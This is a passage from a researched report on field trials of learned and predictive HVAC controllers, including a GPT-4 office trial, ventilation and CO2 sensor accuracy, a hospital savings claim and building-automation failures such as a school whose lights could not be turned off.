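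Part of the difficulty was that the RL controller had to learn both how the house gains and loses heat and how to imitate the existing control from the same training records. Learning how a house gains and loses heat requires records in which the temperature goes up and down. The MPC records had this because the occupants were turning the heating down at night, but the RL records contained mostly constant setpoints. Varying the temperature on purpose would have taught the RL controller more about the house but kept it from faithfully imitating the existing control. The researchers chose imitation, which was supposed to make the controller's first days safe, and knowingly started with an imperfect model.

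The controllers also differed in how they priced discomfort. Every 12 hours, the MPC program searched for the lowest price that would keep predicted PPD under 10%, then raised it slightly for the day and cut it sharply for the night. The RL controller used a fixed price of $3 per degree-hour. On a very cold day, it kept the house one to two degrees below the temperature the occupants had asked for.

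In both February reports of discomfort, however, the setpoint and the measured temperature were 18°C, as the occupants' schedule required at that hour. It was −11°C outside the first time and 0°C the second. The controller had met its target, so its discomfort penalty was zero. A longer learning period would not have helped, and an ordinary thermostat with the same schedule might have drawn the same complaints. The more likely fault was assuming that people are comfortable at a temperature because they once chose it.

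Three voluntary reports from one household are a poor measure of how often people were uncomfortable, because someone who is cold at 2:00 am may get a blanket instead of filling out a survey.

### Where the plan and the house parted

Both controllers planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures. The software therefore sent the temperature it predicted for an hour later as the new setpoint. The manufacturer's control system then determined how much power the heat pump used, which could be quite different from the plan.

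The controllers' temperature readings also differed from the thermostat's. The controllers used a sensor in the return duct, where air from the whole house mixes, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. When the air around the thermostat reached the setpoint, the heating often stopped before it had delivered the planned heat. MPC could allow for this in the next hour's plan, as with any ordinary disturbance. The RL controller also learned from the results, so the mismatch distorted its training data.

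During the month, the model's learned term for heat gained from sunlight drifted below zero, which wrongly implies that sunshine cools the house. The weight on the heat pump's electricity use fell to zero, and the researchers have no clear explanation. Most of the learned values were still changing when the trial ended.

The controller saved energy anyway. Mulayim and colleagues credit the physical structure of the model, which kept its predictions within reasonable bounds even when individual values were wrong. The controller also measured the temperature every hour, so its errors had little time to build up. This is reassuring about the month of the trial, but it makes a low electricity bill weak evidence that a controller's model of the building is accurate, and meter readings alone would not have revealed the sunlight error.

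### Lost messages

Failures of the measurement system or outside software interrupted the RL trial five times, for a total of about seven days. Each repair took a student between half a day and two days.

Communication faults can do lasting damage to a controller that learns. Suppose it sends a setpoint of 20°C, but the message never reaches the thermostat and the house stays at 18°C. If the log records the setpoint as applied, the controller will wrongly learn at its next update that the heating is weak or the house is leaky. An MPC program with a fixed model loses only an hour of control. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and discarding the data if the setpoint hasn't changed.

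In 2024, Wang and Dong published a comparison of controllers in a commercial test bed. As Mulayim and colleagues summarise it, a predictive controller that learned from data cut energy use by more than 50%, and a reinforcement learning (RL) controller cut it by 48%. When controllers failed, the cause was often an operational problem, such as a communication error between programs, rather than the algorithm. The predictive controller needed the most computing while it ran, and the RL controller needed the most training beforehand.

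A building owner who asks only which algorithm is best may overlook a more common problem, which is that good decisions never reach the heating equipment. Occupants of a cold room can't tell this failure from a bad decision.

### Google and DeepMind's cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at Google and DeepMind, describes live experiments at two facilities, conducted with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

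The agent controlled the plant that cools water for a building, but did not choose room temperatures. It had to learn mostly from records of the plant's past operation and stay within limits that protected the machinery and the supply of cold water. These limits also help occupants, since a room can usually stay comfortable if its cooling coil gets enough cold water. But staying within them does not show that a particular room is comfortable.

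The work grew out of cooling Google's own data centres, where the company had reduced the operators' role in stages. An early system recommended actions for them to check and carry out. By 2018 a later version controlled the cooling directly, within safety limits, and operators could switch back to the usual rules at any time. Data centres employ people who watch the cooling around the clock, but few offices and no houses do.

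### A language model in a Yokohama office

The best-known trial of a language model in building control took place in Yokohama, Japan, in early 2024. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to choose settings for seven heating and cooling units in a 322-square-metre office where about 19 people worked on an average day.

Every two hours between 8:00 am and 6:00 pm, the software assembled a prompt with the temperature near each unit, the current setpoints, estimated power use, outdoor conditions and a record of earlier settings and their results. The prompt also included the occupants' votes on a scale like Fanger's, from −3 to +3. GPT-4 then proposed a setpoint for each unit or switched it off. Because GPT-4's answers varied, the software queried it ten times and used the most common answer. The prompt limited setpoints to between 18°C and 26°C.

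In a second version, a model that could interpret images also described a map of the office showing temperatures and people's locations. The locations came from the Bluetooth signals of registered devices.

Human operators checked the proposed settings, and someone entered them by hand. With seven units and five rounds a day, this meant up to 35 settings daily. The results therefore reflect the operators' checks as well as the model's performance.

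Compared with a fixed setting of 23°C, the language-only version cut electricity use by 47.92% and the version with the map by 34.97%. After adjustment for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, the language-only version still used about 50 kWh a day less than the fixed setting, so mild weather does not explain the saving. Discomfort, measured by the votes, fell by about 26% with both versions.

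The trial produced less data than its dates suggest. The seven and a half weeks or so that reviewers report include a gap of more than two weeks. The two test periods contain 30 weekdays, divided among three methods. The language-only version ran for 13 days. The published daily averages are consistent only if the fixed setting, on which every comparison depends, ran for about five days.

#### Silence and the comfort score

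The language-only version had no information about where people were unless they voted. Sawada and colleagues point out that it could switch a unit off while people were sitting nearby, because it had no feedback from them. In this unusual form of false vacancy, the system misses people because they haven't complained. Adding the map corrected this, and in one case the system kept a unit running near a window for people who had not voted. The map version used more energy, some of which may have gone to heating people the language-only version had overlooked.

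The comfort score could not show the problem because it also left out anyone who didn't vote. For each round, the researchers squared the votes from the areas that responded, averaged them and took the square root. Suppose one area votes −2 and the other six vote 0. The score is √(4/7), or about 0.76. If the people in the cold area stop voting, the score falls to 0, the best possible score, even though the room is no warmer.

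The votes may also have improved because people could see that voting had an effect. Under GPT-4, a complaint could bring more heat within two hours, whereas votes changed nothing when the setting was fixed at 23°C. Simpler systems could offer this benefit too.

#### Steady answers and plausible reasons

In an early test with invented room temperatures, only about 30% of GPT-4's answers ranked the rooms consistently. Sawada and colleagues later gave the trial's records to several other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Asking a model to justify its settings from the data made a single answer about as consistent as the most common answer out of ten. With this method, more than 90% of Gemini 2.0's setpoints fell within half a degree of the average of its repeated answers. The researchers call this accuracy, but it measures agreement between a model's answers, which can be high even when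 occupants dislike the temperature.

They also asked three models for an equation that balanced comfort against energy. All three recommended the same settings, but their equations differed, as did the importance they gave to comfort. An operator who approves a setting because the explanation sounds sensible should know that another model could have explained the same setting differently. The tested models are now well behind the best available. Newer ones may be more consistent, but that would not show that an explanation describes how a model reached its answer.

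Neubauer and colleagues class the Yokohama work as near-term, meaning feasible but in need of more field testing. Only four of the 66 papers in their review of language models reached the pilot stage, and two of those describe the Yokohama experiment, so the four papers cover three deployments. None reported sustained use. The reviewers also caution against relying on a study's own label, citing a team that called its work on a hospital's chillers a field study but had tested the controller in a simulation of the plant.

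### Heat from the room next door

A trial that covers only part of a building can overstate the saving even if every meter is accurate, because heat leaks between rooms, as described earlier.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* simulates an example building with two zones. The small zone, a quarter of the floor area, has an advanced controller, while ordinary control keeps the large zone at a constant temperature. For each degree of temperature difference, 45 watts of heat flow between the small zone and the outdoors, and 90 watts between the two zones.

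If the controller holds the small zone one degree colder, its heating drops by 45 + 90 = 135 watts. The large zone's heating rises by 90 watts to make up for the heat it loses through the inside walls. The building as a whole saves 45 watts, a third of what the small zone's meter shows. In general, when prices change slowly,

$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{in}}{\alpha_{out}},$$

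where α<sub>in</sub> is the heat flow per degree to the neighbouring zone and α<sub>out</sub> the heat flow per degree to the outdoors. Here the ratio is 2, so the apparent saving is three times the true one. In a simulation of five very cold days, the heating bills came out almost exactly as the formula predicts:

| | Ordinary control | Advanced control in the small zone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
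| Small zone | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Large zone | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

A report on the small zone alone would show a saving of 18%, but the building's bill would fall by 1.5%. For a room with no outside walls, α<sub>out</sub> is zero, so none of the apparent saving is real.

This problem affects much of the published evidence. Of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, 46 described trials that controlled only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent spaces. Researchers had known about the problem for decades. In the early 1990s, one team precooled the floors adjacent to its test floor to reduce the effect.

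The size of the error depends partly on how the controller saves money. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, simulated a two-storey house for three winter months, with MPC downstairs and a constant temperature upstairs. With a heat pump and a flat electricity price, the downstairs bill fell by $83 but the whole-house bill fell by only $29, so counting only the downstairs savings would overstate the total by 186%. When the price varied with the time of day, the downstairs bill fell by $103 and the whole-house bill by $62, an overstatement of 65%.

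The error was smaller with varying prices because about two-thirds of the true saving came from heating the ground floor in cheap hours and letting it coast through expensive ones. That takes less heat from upstairs than keeping the ground floor cold all day. If r is the saving from shifting heat in time divided by the saving from lower temperatures, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{in}/\alpha_{out}}{1+r}.$$

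For this house α<sub>in</sub>/α<sub>out</sub> is 1.905, and r was 1.924 with the heat pump and varying prices, which gives 0.65. Resistance heaters tripled the bills but hardly changed the percentage overstatements, which were 190% at a flat price and 72% with varying prices.

Both papers give a correction that requires room temperatures, prices and estimates of how heat moves through the building. It recovered the true saving exactly in simulation, but the simulated house was modelled with the same equations as the correction. Khabbazi and Kircher say it still needs testing in a real building, where the heat flows are hard to estimate. Until then, controlling and metering the whole building is safer.

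The Indiana trial did that, so its savings do not have this problem. The Yokohama trial covered one rented office in a larger building. If the office was colder than the spaces around it, some of its heat came from them, and the 47.92% saving is too high by an unknown amount.

### Baselines that are easy to beat

The size of a reported saving depends on the baseline researchers choose. Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, show how much this choice can matter. They simulated a week of summer cooling in a house that was empty from 9:00 am to 4:00 pm. The baseline thermostat stayed at 21°C all week, even when the house was empty.

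With a flat electricity price, an ideal controller with a perfect model and perfect forecasts saved 3.9%. A very simple controller, which used only each hour's temperature limits and an estimate of how fast the house could cool, saved 4.5%. It saved more because it let the temperature go slightly outside the comfort range when people came home. Nearly all of both savings came from relaxing the temperature while the house was empty, which a timer can also do.

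Prediction added more to the savings when prices varied. The simplest controller then achieved only 24% of the ideal saving, while a slightly better one, which used the prices and a rough estimate of how slowly the house responds, achieved 87%. On a flat tariff, an advanced controller may save little more than a timer despite costing more, and a trial that compared it only with a constant thermostat would not show this.

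This doubt applies to both of the occupied trials above. In Indiana, the temperature under ordinary control averaged 19.9°C, although the occupants had asked for lower temperatures at night. The winter trial in a Yokohama office compared GPT-4, which often chose 20°C or switched the heating off, with a constant setting of 23°C. A test against a fixed 20°C, with units off in empty areas, would have shown how much the language model itself added.

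Averages across studies are also hard to interpret. Otoo and colleagues give an average saving of 40%, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable because studies use different baselines and count different parts of the system. In their review, some neural-network controllers that prioritized comfort or air quality saved between 1% and 12%. An owner who expects 40% from a system that is keeping people comfortable may conclude that it is underperforming and tighten its settings until people are uncomfortable.

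### What a month cannot show

Trials of a month or less are likely to miss rare faults that a family will meet over ten years of living with the controller. A fault that occurs on average once a year has only about a 6% chance of appearing in a 23-day trial. Even if a problem never appears in those 23 days, it could still affect up to 12% of days, at 95% confidence.

Both occupied trials also took place in winter, so neither shows what the controllers would do in a heatwave, or in spring when people open windows while the heating is on. This matters most for a controller that keeps learning. The Indiana controller's values were still changing after a month, and the one for sunlight had the wrong sign. Sunlight is a bigger source of heat in May than in January, and the error might have either corrected itself or got worse as the days grew longer.

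Someone would also have to repair the system. Five interruptions in about a month would be around 60 a year. At half a day to two days each, repairs would take 30 to 120 days of skilled work a year for one house. A commercial product would presumably break down less often, but somebody would still have to notice when it did. In Indiana, the researchers were monitoring the system, and the occupants could report discomfort in a survey. A tenant who moves in three years later may not know that a program controls the thermostat.

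Constant attention would also be hard to afford in a commercial version. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take an engineer about nine days for their MPC system and six for RL. One day of that work could cost more than $1,000 in the United States, as much as a typical home would save on energy in several years, so they conclude that the cost per home has to be close to zero. The team has already tried reusing its MPC software with less engineering, for summer cooling in the same house. Without tuning, the job took two days instead of weeks, but the model was not accurate enough to match the savings of the winter trial.

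Human checking may also weaken over time. People approved GPT-4's settings in Yokohama for only a few weeks, while the system was new and under study. At 35 settings a day, a checker would review 8,750 in a working year of 250 days. If nearly all of them are fine, the checker has little reason to keep looking closely.

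## Measurements of ventilation and air quality

People who are too cold can report it, as the occupants of the Indiana house did, but they may not realize when they are getting only a quarter of the intended outdoor air. Carbon dioxide has no smell, people soon stop noticing stale air in a room they have been sitting in, and a headache could have many other causes. Complaints and overrides can therefore correct a wrong temperature but do little to correct wrong ventilation, and an error can last until somebody measures the air.

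### The carbon dioxide balance

People add carbon dioxide to a room at a fairly steady rate, and outdoor air dilutes it. If the number of people and the airflow stay constant for long enough, the concentration settles at

$$C_{in} = C_{out} + \frac{E}{Q},$$

where C<sub>in</sub> and C<sub>out</sub> are the indoor and outdoor concentrations, E is the emission rate and Q is the flow of outdoor air.

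In a hypothetical room, each person breathes out 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second. If the system supplies 10 litres of outdoor air per second for each person, the occupants raise the concentration by 0.005/10, or 500 parts per million (ppm). At a quarter of that airflow, 2.5 litres per second, they raise it by 2,000 ppm. With outdoor air at 400 ppm, the room settles at 900 ppm with the full airflow and 2,400 ppm with a quarter of it. These numbers are realistic. Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings*, equate 700 ppm above outdoors in an office with about 7.5 litres per second per person, and the calculation used here gives 667 ppm for that airflow.

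Carbon dioxide takes time to reach a steady level, so an early reading can hide a serious fault. Half an hour after the person arrives in the one-person, 30-cubic-metre office described earlier, the concentration would be about 626 ppm with full airflow and 679 ppm with a quarter of it. The 53 ppm difference is smaller than the error California allows in a carbon dioxide sensor.

### Demand-controlled ventilation

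Many ventilation systems supply enough air for a full room whether or not the room is full. Demand-controlled ventilation varies outdoor airflow with measured or estimated occupancy. Zhang, Lutes and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Savings for Occupancy-Based Control (OBC) of Variable-Air-Volume (VAV) Systems*, simulated large US offices and found that sensors that only detect presence would cut total energy use by 5.9%, while sensors that count people would cut it by 17.8%. Both figures include lighting savings. Counting therefore appeals to owners, but it makes the air supply depend on the count.

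ASHRAE (2023), in an addendum to its ventilation standard, calculates the required outdoor airflow as

$$Q = R_p P + R_a A,$$

where P is the number of people and A the floor area. R<sub>p</sub> is the airflow per person, and R<sub>a</sub> is the airflow per square metre, which dilutes pollutants from the building itself. While a room is in its normal occupied mode, a controller can reduce the part for people but not the part for floor area. How much protection that gives depends on the room:

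| Room of 100 m² at its default occupancy | Airflow for floor area | Airflow for people | Share left if the count falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, 5 people | 30 L/s | 12.5 L/s | 71% |
| Classroom for ages 9 and over, 35 people | 60 L/s | 175 L/s | 26% |
| Auditorium seating, 150 people | 30 L/s | 375 L/s | 7% |

An occupancy count that is too low can cut a larger share of the airflow in an auditorium, where almost all of it depends on the count, than in an office, where most of the air would keep flowing even at a count of zero. The ventilation standard forbids estimates that give people less air than their actual number requires, averaged over an hour at most, but an operator who has only the faulty count can't detect the shortfall.

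### A false vacancy with the air off

Standby mode also removes the floor-area minimum. ASHRAE's ventilation standard allows outdoor airflow to drop to zero in listed room types when sensors detect nobody, provided that it resumes when they detect someone. California previously required a quarter of the floor-area airflow in such rooms, but its 2019 code allowed zero, according to ASHRAE (2020).

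The energy standard makes that permission a requirement for many zones, much like the California code described earlier. Under an addendum from ASHRAE (2022), the air stays off while the temperature is between the relaxed setpoints, which need to move by only 1°F (about 0.5°C). If the sensor misses someone, that person could therefore lose the whole air supply while the temperature changes by about 0.5°C, which most people would not notice.

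In the small office, one person raises the carbon dioxide level by 600 ppm an hour if no air enters. If the system wrongly judged the room empty and shut off ventilation for two hours, the level would rise from 900 to 2,100 ppm. Once ventilation resumed, it would take about another two hours to fall within 100 ppm of normal. Real rooms leak air, so the rise would usually be slower.

A seated person's body heat, roughly 100 watts, is a partial safeguard because it may warm the room enough to turn on the cooling, which also supplies air. But that air is usually a mixture of outdoor and recirculated air. It may contain less outdoor air than normal, because the same addendum requires many central systems to reduce their outdoor air intake when zones go into standby.

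Sleepers, whom the motion sensors in the Texas house almost always missed, are also the people least able to notice stuffy air.

### How accurate carbon dioxide sensors are

Carbon dioxide sensors can detect people who sit still, but many are inaccurate. Fisk, Faulkner and Sullivan (2007), in *A Pilot study of the accuracy of CO2 sensors in commercial buildings*, tested 44 sensors in nine buildings and found widely varying errors. A larger 2010 study, also from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, covered 208 sensors in 34 commercial buildings.

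Fisk and colleagues checked 90 of the sensors with calibration gases at several known concentrations. At 1,010 ppm, the average error was −9 ppm because high and low readings cancelled out, but the average absolute error was 138 ppm. California's standard requires manufacturers to certify that sensors are accurate to within 75 ppm for five years. At 1,010 ppm, 40% of the sensors were off by more than that, and about 13% were off by more than 300 ppm.

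Age did not consistently predict the size of the error, so replacing sensors every few years would not have solved the problem. No facility manager reported calibrating the sensors after installation. The researchers tested nine of the worst sensors in the laboratory and found that five had essentially failed while still in use. Of these, four gave nearly the same signal at any concentration, and the fifth gave an erratic signal.

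To see what an error does to airflow, suppose a controller holds a room at 860 ppm, the average setpoint that managers reported, with outdoor air at 400 ppm. If the sensor reads e ppm too high (negative if too low), the steady airflow becomes

$$\frac{Q_{actual}}{Q_{intended}} = \frac{460}{460 - e}.$$

| Sensor reading | Actual concentration | Airflow compared with intended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ppm too low | 1,160 ppm | 61% |
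| 75 ppm too low | 935 ppm | 86% |
| 75 ppm too high | 785 ppm | 119% |
| 300 ppm too high | 560 ppm | 288% |

A sensor that reads too high wastes energy, which may show up on a bill, but if it reads too low, people get less air and the energy saved can look like good performance.

If a carbon dioxide sensor sticks at the outdoor level, ASHRAE's control rule reduces airflow to the floor-area minimum, which would leave a full classroom with 26% of its intended air. ASHRAE expects carbon dioxide in such a classroom to be 600 ppm above the outdoor level at full airflow, so it would eventually reach about 2,350 ppm above. The standard requires a return to full airflow when the system detects a failed sensor, but a constant 400 ppm looks like a normal reading from an empty room. Fisk and colleagues suggest adding an alarm for readings that never change, which would catch this fault.

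Even an accurate CO2 sensor can give a misleading reading if it is poorly placed. During meetings in six conference rooms, average CO2 readings at different points on the walls of the same room differed by 43 to 242 ppm. This may be partly because exhaled breath can contain 50,000 ppm of CO2 and some people sat near a measuring point.

*Measurement and Control of Ventilation Rates in Commercial Buildings in California* (Chan, Dutton and Fisk, 2019) tested newer sensors, which did better. The study compared three sensors of each of seven models with a reference instrument for two years in an office, a conference room and a classroom. The average absolute error was 7%, about half the earlier figure. In the office, four of the models stayed within 75 ppm of the reference more than 95% of the time. One model was outside that range more than half the time in all three rooms.

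Sensor accuracy may have improved less between the two studies than the results suggest, because the 2019 test used sensors that researchers had bought and installed, while the 2010 study tested sensors already in place, some of them 13 years old. Chan and colleagues recommend checking sensors soon after installation, because periodic replacement alone does not guarantee accuracy.

They also simulated a sensor that read 100 ppm too low in a crowded small office. Average carbon dioxide during occupied hours rose by about 3%, and HVAC energy fell by 0.6%. The effect was much smaller than the table suggests because the sensor does not always determine the airflow. In mild weather, for instance, the system brings in extra outdoor air for cooling.

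Counting people at the door also introduces errors. Chan and colleagues estimate that an infrared beam at a conference room door would keep ventilation within about 10% of the required rate, and an infrared camera at a building's double doors within about 20%. Measuring the resulting airflow is harder. One commercial airflow meter was accurate to within 3–5% at an air speed of 3 metres per second, but wrong by 50% or more at 0.3 metres per second. Air speeds are typically low when a system supplies only its minimum outdoor air, so the meter is least reliable when occupants have little spare ventilation.

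### Pollutants that do not come from people

Carbon dioxide levels show how much air people have breathed, but not what pollutants the carpet, furniture or photocopier has added. ASHRAE states that its carbon dioxide limits are only for controlling ventilation, not for judging air quality. Emmerich and Taylor had earlier simulated six commercial and institutional spaces out of concern about pollutants whose sources do not depend on occupancy.

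The problem exists even when the occupancy estimate is right. Suppose that materials in the small office emit formaldehyde at a constant rate and that normal ventilation holds the concentration at X. If the room is empty and the ventilation is off, the concentration rises by X every 50 minutes and reaches 3.4X after two hours. Carbon dioxide does not rise, because nobody is there. The next person therefore enters when the formaldehyde concentration is at its highest and the carbon dioxide reading is at its lowest. In practice, formaldehyde would rise less, because rooms leak and many materials emit less as the concentration around them increases.

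Chan and colleagues simulated this effect over a year for a generic pollutant that a building emits steadily. Compared with constant ventilation at the legal minimum, demand-controlled ventilation raised the pollutant's average concentration by around 10% or less in schools and larger offices, 10–20% in small offices and 20–30% in shops. The simulated demand-controlled system still supplied empty rooms with a quarter of the floor-area airflow, so the increase could be larger with systems that shut the air off completely. They suggest that buildings with demand-controlled ventilation need more flushing with outdoor air before people arrive.

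Many buildings get less ventilation than the legal minimum. Chan and colleagues cite measurements in Californian classrooms where carbon dioxide sometimes exceeded 3,000 ppm and ventilation was below 25% of the required rate. Their simulations suggest that demand-controlled ventilation could improve the air in under-ventilated schools with about the same energy use as now. Whether it helps or harms therefore depends partly on how bad the existing ventilation is.

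### Air quality and infection in occupied buildings

Field evidence is weaker for air quality than for energy. *HVAC Energy Savings and IEQ for Occupancy-Based Control by Side-by-Side Experimental Study* reports air quality as a satisfaction rate based on people's perception of the air, which would not reveal an odourless pollutant. The 13-month office trial with floor mats is more encouraging, though its sensors were least reliable at high occupancy, when failing to detect people matters most for ventilation.

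Health studies mostly compare places with higher and lower carbon dioxide levels. Fisk and colleagues cite research linking higher levels to respiratory disease in a jail and to absence from school and office work. The jail was also overcrowded, which spreads disease in other ways, so the association doesn't show how much of the harm came from poor ventilation. A trial that switched occupancy-driven ventilation on and off and counted infections would be a more direct test.

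The balance shows why less ventilation could increase the risk of infection. Dividing the extra carbon dioxide in a room by the concentration in exhaled breath gives the share of each breath that someone has already breathed out. If exhaled breath contains 50,000 ppm, that share is 1% when the room is 500 ppm above outdoors and 4% when it is 2,000 ppm above. If an infected person is present and only ventilation removes the virus, cutting the airflow to a quarter eventually quadruples the amount of virus in the air. Filters, settling and the natural decay of the virus make that increase smaller but don't affect the carbon dioxide reading.

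Undercounting a crowd poses a greater infection risk than missing a lone occupant, who has nobody else to infect. If a system counts 20 people in a room of 40, it could halve the part of the airflow that is based on the number of occupants. A system tested only on whether it detects a lone occupant could still be unsafe for a crowded meeting.

### Laboratories and isolation rooms

Some rooms need ventilation for reasons unrelated to headcount. ASHRAE rules out controlling ventilation by carbon dioxide level in laboratories because the work there may release substances unrelated to breathing. Solvent in an open container, for example, keeps evaporating after everyone has left the room. The ASHRAE standard's airflow per unit of floor area is three times as high for university laboratories as for offices, not counting any special exhaust. ASHRAE also excludes health care spaces where an unknown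 number of infectious people may be present, since an infectious patient breathes out about as much carbon dioxide as a healthy visitor.

An isolation room has to contain its air as well as dilute it. The ventilation system extracts more air than it supplies, which lowers the pressure so that air flows in from the corridor (Curry TB Center, 2023). The CDC, the US public health agency, lists a minimum of 12 total air changes an hour for these rooms, two of them outdoor air. Rooms that protect patients with weak immune systems also need 12, but with the air flowing outward.

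A hypothetical isolation room of 40 cubic metres would need 480 cubic metres of air an hour to achieve 12 air changes. Setting the airflow by headcount, at 10 litres per second for one patient, would supply only 36 cubic metres an hour, less than one air change. Once the source has gone, and if the air is well mixed, 12 changes an hour remove 99% of an airborne contaminant in about 23 minutes, while the headcount-based rate takes about five hours. The room therefore still needs its full airflow after the patient leaves, even though an occupancy sensor would correctly detect that it is empty. If standby mode shut off both supply and exhaust, the room would also lose its pressure difference, and contaminated air could drift into the corridor.

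### The 30% claim at a children's hospital

In June 2026, R-Zero, which sells occupancy-based building control, announced a 30% cut in HVAC energy use at a children's hospital system (R-Zero, 2026). Russo (2026), in *As AI Stresses the Grid, R-Zero Looks to Reduce HVAC Use*, calls the work an internal study. The company says its product, which it calls "Physical AI", was deployed across a 521,000-square-foot facility. It reports that the facility saved 23,000 kWh and spent 66% of operating hours in a low-energy mode, with no loss of comfort.

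R-Zero's own earlier account, *Stanford Medicine Children's Health cuts HVAC energy use 30% with AI-Driven optimization* (2025), describes a narrower target, administrative space on four floors of the hospital in Palo Alto, California. A facilities engineer there reports savings of 30% "in some areas". The main control step is an ordinary rule that switches a space to reduced airflow after 15 minutes without people. The savings may be real, but this description gives no evidence that a learned model produced them.

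The area and the energy figure are also inconsistent if the result covers the whole hospital. *Displacement Ventilation Provides Cornerstone of Hospital Design* (Hans and Pappas, 2020) gives the building's entire conditioned area as 521,000 square feet and its energy use as 179,000 British thermal units per square foot a year. That comes to about 27 million kWh, so 23,000 kWh is less than 0.1% of a year's use. R-Zero does not state the period, but even if the system saved that much in a single month, it would be about 1% of the month's energy. If 23,000 kWh is a 30% saving, the baseline was about 77,000 kWh, which is plausible for a few office areas but not for a hospital's HVAC.

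A timer might have saved much of the same energy. According to R-Zero's *Stanford Medicine Children's Health cuts HVAC energy 30%*, the administrative wings sat empty every evening and weekend while the HVAC kept running. An office that people use 50 hours a week is empty 70% of the time, close to the 66% the system spent in standby. But a timer would leave anyone working late without normal ventilation.

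R-Zero offers its product mainly in exchange for a share of verified savings, according to a July release (R-Zero, 2026). Customers therefore have a reason to check the figures, and the company has a reason to favour high ones. According to the June release, the company measured the results against a pre-project baseline, and the approach won regional ASHRAE awards. According to the 2025 account, the company compares data from the building automation system with the existing control sequences. Neither document includes air quality measurements, and the reported 100% satisfaction concerns temperature.

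An independent test would need separate meters for the fans, heating and cooling that serve these areas. It would also need to run for a full year, alternating weekly between fixed schedules, a well-set timer and occupancy-based control. Someone with no stake in the savings should record occupancy with separate equipment, to detect when the system treats occupied rooms as empty. They should also measure carbon dioxide and formaldehyde with calibrated instruments, especially in the first hour after standby. Because the offices share a building with patients, the tests should also check that reducing airflow to the offices does not change the direction of airflow between the offices and the clinical areas.

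## Incidents in homes, schools and offices

Building failures that make the news are mostly ones people can see or feel, such as lights that stay on all night or a bedroom that goes cold when a thermostat fails. Stale air rarely does, because people seldom notice it. In the best-documented cases, the fault was in ordinary automation, not a learned model. These cases still matter for AI control because learned controllers depend on the same servers, batteries, sensors and repair firms.

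### A school that could not turn off its lights

From August 2021 until February 2023, Minnechaug Regional High School in Wilbraham, Massachusetts, had no practical way to turn off its roughly 7,000 lights. The school opened in 2012 with a networked system that dimmed the lights or switched them off when there was enough daylight. The lights came on when the server that ran the system failed.

The superintendent of a Massachusetts district explained that its high school's lighting system was designed to default to "on" after any fault, so that the building would have light in an emergency such as a fire (Kennedy, 2023, *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000*). That default was reasonable, since a dark school in a fire is far more dangerous than a large electricity bill. The mistake was to provide no way to override it. According to the Massachusetts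 Office of the Inspector General's *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023), the school lacked an override switch, administrative access to the server and backup software to restore the system.

Anyone in the building could see the fault, and the student newspaper broke the story about two months after it began. Teachers could not dim the lights to show a video, according to a Washington Post article in the Press Herald. NBC Boston's *The Lights Have Been On At a Massachusetts School* reports that some teachers removed bulbs from their classroom fixtures and that staff used separate circuit breakers to turn off some of the outdoor lights. Using the breakers indoors would have left whole sections of the building dark, according to WBUR's *There is a light that never goes out in a Wilbraham school*.

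Finding someone to repair the system was hard. Another company had bought the manufacturer, Fifth Light Technology, and the controls were too old to be supported. The firm that installed them had changed hands several times. Campus Safety's *Software Failure, Supply Chain Blamed for School's Inability to Turn Off Lights* reports that even after the district traced the supplier, it took weeks to find someone who knew the system. The district considered and ruled out a software patch and timers, and replacing the whole system would have cost $1.2 million.

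The district spent most of the 18 months waiting. It ordered parts in November 2021 and had them installed in October 2022. The remaining software update needed only four days, but the lights would flicker during the work, so it had to be done during a school holiday. The vendor missed the winter break, which delayed the update until February.

The Inspector General's office estimated that the extra electricity and repairs cost up to $150,000. Kennedy reports that the system had previously saved the district about $2,000 a month for ten years. At the upper estimate, the cost of this failure equaled more than six years of those savings.

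Accounts of the cause conflict. NBC Boston blames a software failure and WBUR a computer glitch, while Newser, citing the student newspaper, says the system failed during a power outage. Kennedy, the Washington Post and the Inspector General's office blame malware. The Inspector General's letter is probably the best account, because it was written after the repair and draws on information from the district. According to the letter, malware corrupted the server, which was designed to be reachable from outside the school. The letter contains no technical evidence, though, and "software failure" could be a loose description of the same event.

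None of these accounts involves a learned model, and any fault that disabled the server would have left the lights on. The replacement system has a manual override. The Inspector General's office also advised schools to plan with vendors for software failures, including by training staff to run the system without outside help.

### A thermostat update in January

In January 2016, a crying baby woke a New York Times columnist at 4:00 am. The family's Nest Learning Thermostat was set to 70°F (21°C), but the baby's room was at 64°F (about 18°C) and the thermostat was off. According to the column, which NDTV republished as *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, the company said a December software update contained a bug that took about two weeks to appear, then drained the batteries of thermostats across the United States.

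A battery fault left the Nest thermostat without the power to carry out its heating schedule. Nothing suggests that the schedule, which the device learns from how people adjust the temperature, was wrong. A conventional programmable thermostat with the same fault would have left the baby just as cold.

Owners could not repair the thermostat from their phones, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline*. The nine-step manual procedure required them to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it by USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and then charge it again for at least an hour. Charging alone took at least an hour and a quarter, and the house would still have been cold at the end. Nest offered to send an electrician to people who could not manage the procedure.

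People who were away could do nothing themselves, and some worried that their pipes would freeze and burst. A San Francisco man who had a similar problem the previous November waited on hold with Nest for more than an hour. While still on hold, he bought a mechanical thermostat at a hardware shop for about $25.

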